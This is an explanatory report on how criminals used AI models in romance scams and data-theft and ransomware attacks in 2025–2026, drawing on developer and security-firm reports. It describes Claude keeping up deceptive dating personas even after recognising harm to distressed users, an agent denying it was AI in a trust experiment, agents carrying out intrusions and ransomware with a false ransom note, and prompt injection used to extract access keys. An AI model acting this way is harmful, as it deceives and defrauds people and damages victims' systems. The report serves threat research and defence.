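In the Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI reported in February 2025, a worker pasted the victim's message into ChatGPT, read the answer and sent it, so each conversation took some of the worker's time. Over the next year, AI developers found scammers leaving more of the conversation to software. Some used a service that suggested replies, and others had a chatbot greet the victim. By April 2026, one app studio was running thousands of fake partners without anyone approving their messages.

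### A bot that suggested replies

In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot that offered romance scammers a choice of AI models. The bot advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" (EQ means emotional intelligence) and used other companies' models to improve profile pictures. It provided replies in several languages for different stages of a scam, for use on people in the United States, Japan and South Korea. In one example, a user asked it to compliment a potential victim.

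The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. This figure counts its customers, not the people they wrote to, so the number of targets could have been much larger. But some customers may not have been scammers, because the bot's username mentioned ChatGPT and not dating. Anthropic does not report what customers paid or whether any victim lost money.

Claude suggested replies, but a person still had to choose one and send it. The bot mainly let scammers use a model without learning how to instruct it or getting an account with an AI company.

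### A dating agency with a chatbot as receptionist

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a scam it called Date Bait, in which a chatbot handled part of the conversation and people handled the rest. The scammers were very likely in Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. One of them gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. The group used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a high-end dating and escort service called Klub Romantis, then paid to show the ads to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.

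A man who followed the link met a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked him to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram. There, an automated system and workers using ChatGPT both wrote to him, though OpenAI does not say how much each contributed. The "receptionist" became more romantic and sexually explicit, then invited him to join a dating platform, where AI-generated announcements congratulated fictitious clients on winning prizes.

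Next, a "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the man to complete a series of "missions", such as putting down a deposit for a hotel, backing one of the women in a contest or paying for a VIP card. Each mission cost more than the last. This was a task scam that promised a date instead of wages. The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill", and collected it by inventing fees. Once the man had sent as much as he could, they blocked him.

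The scammers therefore used the chatbot mostly at the start, when a clumsy reply would lose a man who had not yet paid. People were more involved once he was close to paying. ChatGPT also produced daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value, but the scammers calculated that value themselves. GTG-2002, by contrast, had Claude work out the ransom.

OpenAI reports that one letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. It converts this to $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is about $1,200. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim, and scam workers may exaggerate to their supervisors. OpenAI's statement that the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month"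 is therefore an estimate.

OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements were a key reason men responded. It could not reliably compare the scams it had disrupted, but judged that how a scam reaches its targets matters a lot, however much AI it uses.

### Fake lawyers for people already defrauded

The same report describes False Witness, a scam that targeted people who had already lost money to another scam. The scammers, again very likely in Cambodia, invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the money. They also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud.

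The "lawyers" claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and promised to charge nothing until they had recovered everything. Then they said they had the money and asked for a 15 percent "service fee" to release it. Other "lawyers" asked for consultation fees or a deposit to activate an account. Victims had to pay in cryptocurrency and send a screenshot as proof.

Recent scam victims are profitable to advertise to because they have paid a scammer before and badly want the money back. The FBI warned that the scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

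The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for American English or the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make fake bar association cards and lawyers' registration records, and to write confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from asking anyone else for help. Judging by the scammers' messages, individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI does not mention an automated chatbot in this scam, so organised scammers were still using ChatGPT in 2026 much as they had a year earlier.

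### GTG-15001: 4,700 personas and 25,000 people

The dating-app studio that Anthropic labels GTG-15001 automated far more of the conversation. It ran more than 20 apps for users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages.

That is nearly 170,000 messages a day, or about 94 over the two weeks for each of the 25,000 people. Sending that many would take about 280 workers, each sending one message a minute for ten hours every day. Anthropic does not say whether the total includes the users' own messages. If it does, the number of workers might be half that.

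The studio instructed the personas never to admit they were automated, to put off requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software faked likes and profile visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

About three in four profiles in a user's feed were Claude personas. The rest belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They could withdraw their earnings once they passed a low threshold. Their main job was to appear live on video and follow users from a real social media account, which the personas could not do. When no worker was available, the app could show a pre-recorded video instead.

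AI did much of the workers' writing too. A smaller model suggested three replies for each match, and the worker tapped one. If the worker didn't respond in time, Claude replied automatically, so a user matched with a real person may still have received some of Claude's messages.

A user who had seen one match live on video had good evidence that the app contained real people, which made the other profiles easier to believe. Anthropic does not say how many workers there were. Applied to the whole network's 4,700 personas, the three-to-one ratio would imply nearly 1,600 workers, but that ratio describes only the profiles users saw.

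Matching and messaging used up an allowance, which users refilled by buying in-app coins. In an ordinary romance scam, the false partner eventually has to ask for money, which may make the victim suspicious. This app charged for more messages, much as an honest dating app might, so the persona only had to keep the conversation going. Anthropic does not describe any persona asking for a loan or suggesting an investment.

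| Step | Date Bait | GTG-15001 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Scammers chose the audience; ChatGPT wrote the advertisements | Users swiped through profiles in the apps; how the studio attracted them is unreported |
| Gaining access or trust | A chatbot at first, then also people using ChatGPT | Claude, with paid workers for video calls and follows |
| Finding what is worth money | Scammers estimated how much each victim could pay | No use of AI reported; the apps charged for activity |
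| Setting the demand | Scammers calculated the final payment | The apps charged in coins; who set the prices is unreported |
| Persuading the victim to pay | "Mentors" sent messages written by ChatGPT | Claude kept the conversation going |
| Receiving the payment | Bank transfers and digital wallets; the account holders are unreported | In-app purchases; the apps could also use outside payment processors |
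| Making the money usable | Unreported | Unreported |

Anthropic does not report the price of the coins, the studio's income or how many users paid. All 25,000 people were deceived about who they were talking to, but some may never have bought a coin. Small charges can add up even when no single payment seems worth reporting to the police.

### Why Claude rarely refused

Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Any single conversation looked like one on an ordinary companion app, where users know the character is artificial. Nothing in it showed that the studio promised real people and charged for messages.

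Missing context does not fully explain every case. In a small number of samples, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and had enough information to object, but still answered in persona. Some of these were conversations in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had already found a similar problem in automated filters. They had a model generate 250 week-long romance-scam conversations that stopped before the request for money, then ran three companies' filters on every message. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6 percent of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2 percent of the romance scams. OpenAI's flagged 18.8 percent of the romance scams, but for the wrong reasons, such as labelling a harmless joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. When the researchers checked,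 none of the three filters had correctly identified a single romance scam.

The researchers suggest looking for patterns in how a conversation develops, such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of money. That could catch a scam like Date Bait. It would be less useful against GTG-15001, because the app collected the money and the persona never had to mention it.

### What scam workers reported

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most of the 145 were low-level workers, predominantly trafficking survivors, but 30 had held more senior or specialised jobs, such as manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers asked about AI from late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They found people through charities, survivor networks and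 existing contacts, so the sample was not random. The interviews are still much better evidence than the accounts of the three former workers who spoke to Reuters.

According to the study's abstract, 87 percent of scam labour consists of conversational tasks that AI could readily take over. The number comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent of whom found victims and built up their trust, almost entirely through text. The other 13 percent managed the operation, extracted the money, laundered it or maintained the technology. How much of the conversational work AI could do is the researchers' judgement.

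Some insiders described trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once, but none reported a model handling the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than API access. GTG-15001, by contrast, paid its workers and got its access to Claude through resellers. Some resellers sell at a steep discount, but Anthropic does not report what the studio paid.

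In every compound the insiders described, senior specialists took over to extract the money. The researchers expect this to continue even if AI takes over the earlier conversation, because the final stage is short and a mistake then can waste weeks of work.

### A week with a human and an AI

To test whether AI could build the trust a scam needs, the researchers recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form online relationships. Each volunteer chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the volunteers were not told that either was an AI. Both partners followed a plan adapted from scammers' playbooks and kept the conversations platonic. Twenty-two volunteers finished the study.

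On questionnaires afterwards, the volunteers gave the AI higher overall trust scores (*p* = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would occur about seven times in a thousand if there were no real difference). The AI scored clearly higher on emotional trust and on how connected people felt. It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale designed for online trust, but chance could plausibly explain those differences (*p* = 0.076 and 0.085).

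On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform in a real scam. The AI persuaded about ten of the 22 volunteers (46 percent), and the human persuaded about four (18 percent).

However, the AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle game, so some of the difference in results may come from which app people wanted. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas a scam worker may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers might have done better.

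The volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI. One called it "a very good listener", and another said its company was almost addictive. Constant attention is an advantage for a scammer's software, but the experiment cannot show how much of the extra trust came from attention rather than from what the AI wrote. The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, whereas a stranger who receives an unexpected message can ignore it.

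When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained some clues. One volunteer asked the AI during the week whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed the denial. A warning beforehand might therefore help, though the experiment did not test one.

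The study is good evidence that a 2025 model could befriend people for a week at least as well as briefly trained amateurs. It is much weaker evidence that AI would collect more money than professional scammers do, because none of the volunteers had to risk their own money.

### Live video and cloned voices

GTG-15001 paid people to appear on video, but other fraudsters have used false video since at least 2024. In the best-known case, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup authorised transfers of HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) after a video conference with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Kong reports in *‘Everyone looked real’* that everyone else on the calls was fake. The Standard reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five accounts within a week.

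*LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, says the fraudsters prepared the video in advance from public clips and recordings of the executive's voice. The employee and the fraudster did not interact during the meeting. The fraudster gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. The reply also describes a call in May 2024 that lasted nearly half an hour and cost another company almost HK$4 million. Police believed this call also used altered public video.

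The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a similar scam in Singapore two years later. A man received a message from someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet, who asked for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. A forged letter from the prime minister promised repayment within 15 business days. After a Zoom meeting that appeared to include the prime minister, the man transferred at least S$4.9 million to a company's bank account.

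Police later obtained the footage. The Singapore Police Force says in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) that the speech did not match the speakers' lips and all came from one account, which suggested a recording. The fake prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance, but the fraudsters could have prepared that line once they knew he was coming. A person posing as a lawyer contacted the victim separately to persuade him to pay.

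A recording can work when the victim expects only to listen, as an employee might with a senior executive or a businessman with a prime minister, but a romantic partner has to answer questions. Scammers therefore use face-swapping software, which replaces a person's face with another while they speak live. Lo's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* reports that police arrested 27 members of a group that did this in video calls and took HK$360 million (US$46 million). According to Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024), the software worked in real time and the scammers also altered their voices. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 31 over deepfakes used to scam victims* describes a second group that made more than HK$34 million from deepfake romance and investment scams. Both sums are the groups' total proceeds, so they do not show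 how much the deepfakes added.

By 2025 face-swapped calls were common in the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders they asked about AI described uses of false faces, voices or images, such as brief calls to "verify" a persona. Compounds also recruit people, whom they call "AI models", to make the calls. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) cites WIRED's finding that job advertisements mention around a hundred live video calls a day, which would be one every six minutes in a ten-hour shift. Frank on Fraud's *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job* describes hundreds of people offering to do this work on one Telegram recruitment channel, including one whom the writer recognised from an attempt to defraud his mother two months earlier.

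Calls that use cloned voices are harder to count. The Independent cites a poll by the company Hiya in which 26 percent of UK consumers said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year. The average reported loss was £13,342. But Hiya sells protection against such calls, and people cannot reliably tell a cloned voice from a good impression or a poor connection. Scammers can also disguise their voices without AI, using a device that costs less than $40.

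No model in these cases held a live video conversation with a victim by itself. With face-swapping, the person on camera no longer has to look like the persona, but someone still has to take the call. This limits a scam only somewhat, because one person can make dozens of short calls a day while a model writes the messages in between. GTG-15001 used workers' real faces, perhaps because it was already paying them for follows from real social media accounts, which face-swapping could not supply.

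## 2026: data theft and ransomware carried out by AI agents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state hackers, whom it labels GTG-1002, had used Claude for most of the tactical work in a spying campaign. By September 2026, the company had found this method, in which a person sets the goal and AI agents carry out the intrusion, in every class of attacker it investigated, including financially motivated criminals.

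In the criminal cases involving Claude, Anthropic could follow the attackers' activity through their sessions with the model. Evidence of other attacks in 2026 comes from security firms, which examined hacked machines or found servers that the criminals had left open to the internet.

### The ShinyHunters affiliates

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several people it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. They had their own tools and seemed to work separately, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation.

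Most of their break-ins began with stolen or leaked credentials. The French speaker who owned the card shop had ten rented servers download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for access keys that developers had left in the code. These keys and stolen logins for the code-hosting site GitHub provided the initial access in most of the confirmed breaches linked to that person.

Another affiliate appeared to specialise in companies that supply software to other companies. After breaking into one provider, it extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. It also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says "AI agents performed nearly all of the work".

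The agents averaged about one set of tokens a minute over the 34 hours, but this rate is a poor measure of how hard they were working. The tokens came from a store of active logins, which an intruder can copy in bulk, so the number taken depends mainly on how many the provider was keeping.

The number of organisations affected also depends on the provider. In a different theft, an affiliate took data from thousands of customers of a software company. This theft reached many more organisations than the other, although Claude had a more limited role, helping the intruder understand the company's systems and building tools to copy the data.

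At one software company, the intruder went from first access to bulk theft within hours. At another victim, a single stolen developer token led to full control of the cloud environment (the rented servers and storage the company ran on) in roughly three hours. Anthropic attributes such speed to handing the work to AI, but it gives no times for similar break-ins without AI. It also does not say how much of the three hours Claude worked without instructions.

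### How the affiliates sought money

In one of the more serious thefts, a technology provider lost more than a terabyte of data, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. The thieves published the data on a website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. Affiliates also accessed systems holding tens of millions of an airline's passenger records, and claimed they could control the charging current of an energy company's car chargers in customers' homes.

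Besides extorting victims, the affiliates sold data and access, stole money directly and kept large collections of data to use as leverage later. They tested stolen credentials and graded them by resale value before using or selling them, but Anthropic does not say whether a model did the grading.

One affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. These self-reported bounties, of $2,000 and $5,000, are the only payments with a stated amount in Anthropic's account of the group. Anthropic does not report what ransoms the affiliates demanded or whether anyone paid.

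### What "nearly all of the work" covers

Anthropic makes its statement about the agents right after describing the theft of the customers' data and the login tokens. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* applies the statement to the tokens. In either reading, the statement covers work inside the provider's systems, but it may not cover the first break-in and does not cover what happened to the data afterwards.

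However, Anthropic cautions that people in the hacking cases it describes are still heavily involved in selecting targets, making money from the findings and reviewing the results.

| Money step | "Nearly all of the work" in the 200-customer theft | Anthropic's caveat about its hacking cases |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Not covered | People heavily involved |
| Gaining access or trust | Covers spreading from the provider to its customers' data; may not cover the first break-in | Not mentioned |
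| Finding what is worth money | Covers searching for data and copying it | People review the results |
| Setting the demand, persuading the victim, receiving the payment and making the money usable | Not covered | People heavily involved in "monetization" |

The two statements are compatible because they mostly concern different steps. They overlap in the third step, where agents can collect the data and a person can then decide what is valuable.

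The caveat is imprecise because "monetization" could cover four of the seven steps, and Anthropic does not say whether people did all of this work or only approved it. A model could also have helped even if people were heavily involved, as Claude did when it worked out ransom amounts for GTG-2002.

"Target selection" can also be a small decision. Someone who searches 1.8 million apps for leaked keys decides where to look, but the search determines which companies turn up. That person then only has to choose among those whose keys work.

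### GTG-50020's thefts

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor, wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for roughly 26 gigabytes of one victim's data while it was breaking into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. Anthropic gives a single price range for extorting the victim and selling the data on criminal forums, so it is unclear how much the actor wanted from the victim and how much from other buyers. Anthropic also does not say how the actor arrived at the figures.

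The actor chose the targets and left the rest to agents. In one system, the actor wrote a file for each target that set out what to attack. Several agents then looked for weaknesses at the same time, retested what they found and added it to a report before the system moved on to the next target. In a second system, agents searched websites for flaws and exploited them without supervision.

GTG-50020 later targeted AI companies. The actor fed malicious instructions to a system that one AI vendor used for automated testing, and got it to reveal the access keys it held. In a follow-up campaign, the actor had this approach repeated with small changes against about thirty AI companies in about four days.

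The stolen keys could be sold or used for further attacks, but the actor said the goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed. The agents made it easy to try the same idea thirty times, but this did not help the actor find a new one when it failed.

### JADEPUFFER: a ransom that could not buy anything back

In July 2026 the cloud-security firm Sysdig described what it considered the first documented ransomware attack carried out from start to finish by a language model. It named the operator JADEPUFFER. According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the attack began on a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. A known flaw in Langflow let strangers run code on the server.

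An AI agent searched this server for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then attacked the real target, a separate database server, where it logged in with the administrator's password. Sysdig did not see where the password came from. Someone may have given it to the agent.

The database held 1,342 configuration records, the settings that a company's programs need to find and work with each other. The agent encrypted all of them, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note in a new table. It generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never stored or sent it. Unless someone had saved that output, nobody could have decrypted the records, even if the victim paid.

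The agent then deleted entire databases. In a code comment, it described them as "high-ROI" (return on investment) and wrote that it had already backed up the data to another server. Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. If no copy existed, the criminal had no data to sell back or threaten to publish.

Ordinary ransomware groups keep the decryption key safe because it is what victims pay for, and a victim who pays and gets nothing may warn others not to pay. JADEPUFFER's agent did enough damage to give the victim a reason to pay, but left the operator unable to restore the data in return.

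### What the note contained

The ransom note said the victim's data had been encrypted and gave a Bitcoin address and an email address. The text Sysdig published does not name a sum, so the victim would have had to email to find out the amount.

The note wrongly claimed that customer data and personal information had been encrypted. The code Sysdig captured encrypted only the configuration records and deleted other databases. The note probably also named a stronger form of encryption than the agent had used, although this made no difference to the victim.

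Scholes (2026) writes in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, an article for the security firm Expel, that there was "no bitcoin address for extortion". Sysdig's copy of the note shows that this is incorrect as worded. Aaron Walton, the Expel analyst quoted in the article, says instead that the criminals did not provide "their" Bitcoin address, which could mean that the address belonged to someone else.

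The Bitcoin address is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a language model could easily have reproduced it from its training data. It is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions, and each deposit was moved out immediately. Clark suggests that either the model supplied the example and a stranger collects whatever people send there, or the operator controls the address and gave it to the agent. Sysdig could not tell which, so the address's past income is not evidence of what JADEPUFFER earned.

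### How autonomous was the agent?

Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of code from the operation. Clark gives four reasons for thinking that a language model controlled the attack.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the code explained each action and ranked databases by their value | A model wrote the code | Whether a person ran it |
| A 15-line correction followed 31 seconds after a failed login | A model read the result and wrote the fix | Who set the goal |
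| The agent understood planted text and acted on it, in sessions weeks apart | A language model, and not a fixed script, was reading what it found | Whether anyone approved its actions |
| The Bitcoin address matches a well-known example | A model may have made up the payment details | Whether the operator supplied the address |

The failed login is the most useful of these. The agent had created a new administrator account, but its password did not work. The agent tested another password and tried a new way of creating one, then deleted the faulty account and recreated it. The login succeeded eleven seconds after this correction. A person could have pasted in code from a chatbot, but would have struggled to read each result and respond this quickly throughout a 600-step attack.

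The fourth reason is much weaker, since Clark treats it as an open question. The other three are good evidence that the model carried out the intrusion without a person writing its commands. They cannot show that the model conceived the crime, because Sysdig had no access to the operator's instructions to it.

This is the basis of Walton's objection. He says many reports on the case left out the operator, who directed the model and can be held responsible. He also thinks the operator was unskilled, because they let the model encrypt a system without making sure they would have the key.

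Walton and Clark disagree less than the headlines suggest. Sysdig also assumes that there was an operator, and uses "agentic threat actor" to mean an operator whose ability to attack comes from an AI agent. The missing key partly supports both of them. An experienced extortionist would probably have asked for a recoverable key, and anyone who had checked the code before it ran might have noticed the problem. An inexperienced person seems to have started the agent and not supervised it closely.

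The known facts still don't amount to a complete extortion operation. The agent broke in, did the damage and wrote a threat, but it is not known to have specified a ransom amount, corresponded with the victim or received any money.

### A second attempt, with a key that could be sold

The operator soon returned to the same Langflow server with a proper ransomware program, which Clark (2026) described on 20 July in *JADEPUFFER evolves*. The new program locked the encryption key so that only someone with a matching private key could release it. If the operator had kept that private key, they could sell a victim's files back.

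The program looked for about 180 types of file, including many used to store AI models and their training data. Sysdig estimated that rebuilding one specialised model would cost a company between $75,000 and $500,000, which is roughly what the files are worth to a victim without a backup. A victim with a recent backup would have little reason to pay, because the program could not send data out and Sysdig saw no data theft or leak site.

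The new ransom note told victims to email for payment instructions and promised a key within 48 hours. It said the key would be permanently deleted if they did not write within seven days. Sysdig links the attacks mainly because both notes gave the same email address. The repeated address also makes it less likely that the agent invented the contact details in the first note.

An agent again worked on the break-in. When it could not download the ransomware directly, it spent under five and a half minutes writing a series of scripts to get the program onto the underlying machine, correcting each one after it failed. Clark does not say who wrote the ransomware. The operator may have learned from the first attack, or asked a model for a better program and got one that handled the key correctly.

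After the first attack, the security firm ZeroFox judged autonomous agents unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that did not work. The first note supports this, but the flaw with the key lasted less than three weeks. ZeroFox had seen no one selling ready-made toolkits for such attacks, and expected the next autonomous ransomware campaign to come from an unknown or little-respected group. Later ransomware cases involved established names, although people directed more of the work.

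### The timing of the attack on UK schools

In September 2026 an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM broke into a group of schools in the UK and stole financial data, according to *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026). The security firm Bitdefender investigated and concluded that a person and a language model had probably shared the work. Bitdefender had no prompts to examine, and inferred the model's part largely from when commands arrived.

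Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* gives an example from 13 September. The attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, tried it with one small change 49 seconds after that, and then tried a complete rewrite for a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person writing the commands by hand would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change.

Bitdefender found the same pattern across nine retries. The attacker took 40 to 101 seconds to try again, however much of the command had changed. Starting a new task took minutes. Before the sequence on 13 September, for instance, simpler commands had arrived two to sixteen minutes apart, about the pace of someone reading the results and deciding what to do next. Baciu attributes this to a person choosing each task and a model handling the errors.

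Other details suggest that a model was involved. The attacker's scripts had numbered versions and labelled their output. One command for the schools' backup software used connection details that did not match the manufacturer's manual. A model writing from memory could make this mistake, but people make it too, so it is only weak evidence.

The times are better evidence that a model wrote the retries than that it ran them. Bitdefender never saw the attacker's computer and could not identify the model or rule out that someone was pasting error messages into a chatbot and pasting the answers back. Pasting by hand would also produce fairly even gaps, because a long command takes no longer to paste than a short one. JADEPUFFER's agent sometimes responded within 12 to 19 seconds, so gaps of 40 seconds or more would leave time for a person to paste the commands, but they could equally come from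 a slower model.

Whether the model was an adviser or an operator depends on this unknown detail, though it made no practical difference to the schools. Much of the suspected AI work went into connecting the schools' separate computer networks so that accounts from one could log in to another. This work is error-prone, and Baciu thinks it suits a model that can read an error and try again. Companies rarely make such connections, so he recommends setting an alarm for them.

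The attacker used no new techniques and, apart from the program that encrypted the files, relied on tools that come with Windows and a few that anyone can download.

### Aurora and the Cursor agent

Investigators know more about Aurora, a ransomware group active since April 2026, because one of its affiliates left a working directory open to the internet. The directory contained chats with Cursor, a coding agent now owned by SpaceX.

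The security firm CloudSEK (2026) found that this Russian-speaking affiliate had compromised more than twenty organisations in nine countries between April and July. Four later appeared on Aurora's leak site. CloudSEK describes Cursor mainly as a planning tool, which the affiliate used in the final weeks to write out attacks step by step.

Another firm, Gambit Security, describes the agent taking a more active part. *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports that the criminals used Claude through Cursor in attacks on ten victims, starting on 8 April. They gave the agent a password or an existing way into the network, then had it explore the victim's systems and try to gain more control. Most commands failed at first. The agent revised them, and some eventually worked, while others produced only a report on what it had tried.

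Accounts of Gambit's study differ slightly on when the activity ended. Coker gives 26 May, but OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* gives 21 May, which fits better with the article's description of six weeks of logs. The article also says that Reuters counted at least seven confirmed breaches, so the agent's presence in ten investigations or attacks does not mean that there were ten successful ransoms.

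Sophos, a third security firm, recovered material from Cursor in late August. Markovic (2026) says in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that agents mapped networks, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little human input. In some victims' networks, the agents took control of the accounts and computers, and three of those victims later appeared on the leak site. People controlled the break-ins and the launch of the ransomware.

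An agent can run many failed commands with little human input because it can try again without asking anyone. The three studies are not all independent, however. Markovic notes that CloudSEK and Gambit apparently worked from the same exposed directory, but emphasised different uses of Cursor.

For Aurora, unlike JADEPUFFER, there is also evidence that a victim agreed to pay. CloudSEK gained access to the record of one negotiation, which ended in a settlement. CloudSEK does not report any AI involvement in the negotiation or in moving the money.

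### Newer cases: approval for each sensitive step

By the autumn, other ransomware affiliates had made similar mistakes with their own servers. In October, The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reported on affiliates who had targeted an estimated 62 organisations. They used AI to break in and steal data, with a person approving the work. The estimate does not show how many of the 62 they got into.

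The most recent case became public at the end of November. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes another open server that CloudSEK found, which belonged to an affiliate of the ransomware group Rhysida. It held ransomware, the affiliate's notes in Russian, and files taken from victims in Europe, Asia and the Americas. The affiliate had used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

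A coding agent may start a new session with no memory of the last one. The affiliate solved this with handover notes that listed the target, the access the agent already had and the rules that applied. Each victim had its own folder with a task, a list of facts and a record of progress. Some notes listed batches of networks assigned to an "ops-agent" that worked on the affiliate's instructions.

One rule barred the agent from trying stolen passwords without the affiliate's permission. According to CloudSEK, the agent did much of the searching and preparation, while the affiliate set targets and approved sensitive actions. The rule is more specific evidence than Anthropic's general caveat because in it a criminal wrote down one of the decisions they wanted to keep for themselves. The affiliate may have worried that a careless login would alert the victim.

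The agent did not make the affiliate especially successful. One scan checked hundreds of thousands of UK internet addresses for a particular flaw without a confirmed hit. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* reports that all confirmed access came through a leaked password, a default password or software the owner had not updated. Criminals could have found these familiar weaknesses without AI, though perhaps not in as many places at once.

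LeMagIT's *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* (2026) reports that a growing number of ransomware brands have affiliates who use AI in their attacks. Some of this growth may come from better detection. Several of the cases came to light because criminals forgot to protect a server, and criminals who do protect their servers are harder to count.

### Theft without a ransom

Criminals who steal something they can spend don't have to negotiate with a victim. In another CloudSEK investigation, Panwar describes a Chinese-speaking operator who ran a fleet of AI coding agents against poorly protected systems anywhere on the internet and against companies that deal in cryptocurrency. This operator, too, had left a home directory open to the public.

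According to CloudSEK, the operator sent tasks over Telegram to the agents, which carried out the intrusions unattended. The agents sent back passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys. The operator also earned money by mining cryptocurrency, which means using computers to generate new coins.

Anyone who holds a wallet key can transfer the coins without the owner's consent. The thief does not have to work out what the victim can afford, write a threat or wait for an answer, and so avoids two of the steps that caused JADEPUFFER trouble. An agent that finds a usable key has little left to do to get the money, whereas an agent that copies a customer database still needs someone to buy it or pay to keep it private.

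## Negotiating, collecting and laundering the money

Most extortionists have to persuade a victim to pay and then turn the payment into money they can spend. AI developers see little of this, so most of the evidence comes from firms that advise victims, companies that trace cryptocurrency and the US Treasury. These organizations can rarely tell whether a criminal used AI.

### How a ransom negotiation runs

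The ransom note, which a model may have written, usually tells the victim where to make contact. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, covers 7,395 reports about ransomware incidents from banks and other financial firms. Among the reports that named a channel, 67 percent mentioned Tor, a network that hides where its users and websites are, and 28 percent mentioned email. On Tor, the victim or a hired negotiator usually exchanges messages with the criminals on the criminals' website. The two sides agree on a sum, the victim pays and the criminals hand over a decryption key, though some then ask for more money.

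In Help Net Security's *Ransomware negotiation tactics have turned into a business process* (2026), Dave Ross of the security firm Intel 471 discusses tactics such as studying the victim beforehand and test decryption, in which criminals unlock a sample file to show that they have a working key. Criminals also apply several kinds of pressure at once. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a quarterly review from Coveware by Veeam, which handles extortion cases for victims, warns that attackers may first send a sample of the stolen data to the victim's clients so that the clients push the victim to pay.

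Each side in a ransom negotiation wants to know the other's limit. GTG-2002 had Claude estimate the victim's limit from stolen financial records, but the victim's own negotiator may already know it. Angelo Martino negotiated ransoms for DigitalMint, a firm that helps companies through ransomware attacks, while secretly working with the attackers, according to TechSpot's *This ransomware negotiator was paid to fight hackers* (2026). He was sentenced to 70 months in prison, and officials said he had helped cheat victims out of more than $75 million (Holt, 2026, *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*).

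### What the victim is buying

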